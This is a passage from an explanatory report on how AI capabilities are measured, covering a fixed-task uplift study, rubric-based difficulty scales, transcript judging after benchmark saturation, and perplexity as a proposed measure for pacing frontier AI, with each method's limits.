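But the tasks aren't fixed. As researchers trust agents more, they may give them harder work, which would keep the success rate down even as the agents improved. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this. Outsiders also can't rerun the tasks on a rival's model, so it is hard to use these figures to compare two companies' models on one scale.

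A controlled experiment can measure how much faster people complete a fixed task with a newer model. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

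The result is measured in hours saved, so the method works even when both groups complete the task, because the group with the better model finishes sooner. However, the method is slow and expensive, since every comparison takes days of skilled people's time. A speed-up on one script is also weak evidence about other research, and there is a limit to how fast the script can run. Once both groups could reach that limit, their results would be much the same.

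### Scales with described levels

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes in words what each level of difficulty demands. Its 18 rubrics cover demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A language model rates every item on each rubric, so one item might rate high on knowledge and low on reasoning. By contrast, the ECI's points have no meaning of their own, and a time horizon describes a task only by its length.

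They then tested 15 language models on 63 tasks. A model's ability on one scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Profiles of these abilities predicted whether a model would get a given item right, and did so better than rival methods on kinds of task the predictor had not seen.

The levels keep their meaning when stronger models arrive because a rubric defines them without reference to any model's score. This is why the researchers say that the scales don't saturate. But a set of items still can. If a model succeeds on nearly every item at the highest level, its ability is somewhere above that level, and only harder items can show how far. The harder items also need correct ratings, which are more difficult to produce as the items become too hard for the rating model or the people checking it to solve.

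### What right answers still reveal

Two models can solve the same problem, one directly and the other after several wrong turns. They get the same score, but their transcripts (the full records of how they worked) differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether that difference can reveal which model is more capable.

The researchers simulated saturation with old results. They selected the items that the three strongest models from one half-year had all answered correctly, then collected transcripts of correct answers to the same items from the next half-year's models. A language model judge compared these transcripts in pairs with those of the older models, whose capabilities were known. The researchers used its judgments to estimate each newer model's capability, then checked the estimate against that model's results on harder items withheld from the judge.

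Across 16 models and four subjects, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores, a 5.3-fold reduction. In the capability scale's units, the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 to 0.5.

The baseline is very weak. Every answer in the test is correct, so the scores contain no information, and the baseline predicts that each new model will have the average capability of the older ones. New models are usually better than old ones, so its predictions will tend to be too low. A forecaster who added six months of ordinary progress to the average would probably do better without reading any transcripts.

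| Subject | Squared error of the baseline | Squared error of pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

On the study's main test, which also accounts for how stable the predictions are, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, judging did not beat the baseline in four of the ten half-years tested. Simpler methods, such as measuring transcripts' length and style or having the judge score each transcript separately, were less reliable overall.

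The useful parts of the transcripts differed by subject. In coding, hiding the model's reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, while hiding its tool use made no difference. In cybersecurity, hiding either one raised the error about fourfold. Companies often keep their models' reasoning private, but on coding tasks, judging without it still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

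The judge's worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models of that half-year and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which the judge placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Their long chains of reasoning explain only part of the error, which was still 3.37 when the chains were hidden. Judging relies on new models working much as old ones did, only better, and it underestimated progress just when the pace changed. Transcripts are therefore more useful for ranking models of a familiar kind than for detecting an acceleration.

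### Perplexity

All the measures so far need tasks. Perplexity needs only text. A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next, and its perplexity on a passage of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p),

where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

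In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models (models that have been through pre-training only) over time and asked other companies to do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports. OpenAI proposed using the measure to pace the frontier, meaning to agree on limits to how fast or how far AI should advance. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) attributes the proposed measure to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* adds that OpenAI also suggested using it to help understand progress.

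Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly. Every token adds a little evidence, so a long text gives a precise result, and there is no floor at which weak models all score the same. Research on emergent abilities found that pre-training loss, the logarithm of perplexity, can improve while a benchmark score is still at chance.

Perplexity has a lower limit, because no model can predict text perfectly. If the lowest possible perplexity on some text is 5.0, a fall from 7.4 to 7.3 closes 4% of the gap to that minimum, while a fall from 5.2 to 5.1 closes half of it. Nobody knows the actual minimum, so an analyst can't tell whether a flattening curve means that research has slowed or that models are close to the limit.

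Perplexity also cannot be compared directly between companies whose models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −400, but one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their perplexities are then 7.4 and 5.0, though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the logarithm by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, but the companies must also test on the same text, and none of their models can have trained on it.

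Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model after pre-training.

The speed-up that came with reasoning models supports the first objection, because developers train these models by reinforcement learning on top of a base model. Two reasoning models built on the same base model can differ greatly in what they can do, and the base model's perplexity cannot be used to tell them apart.
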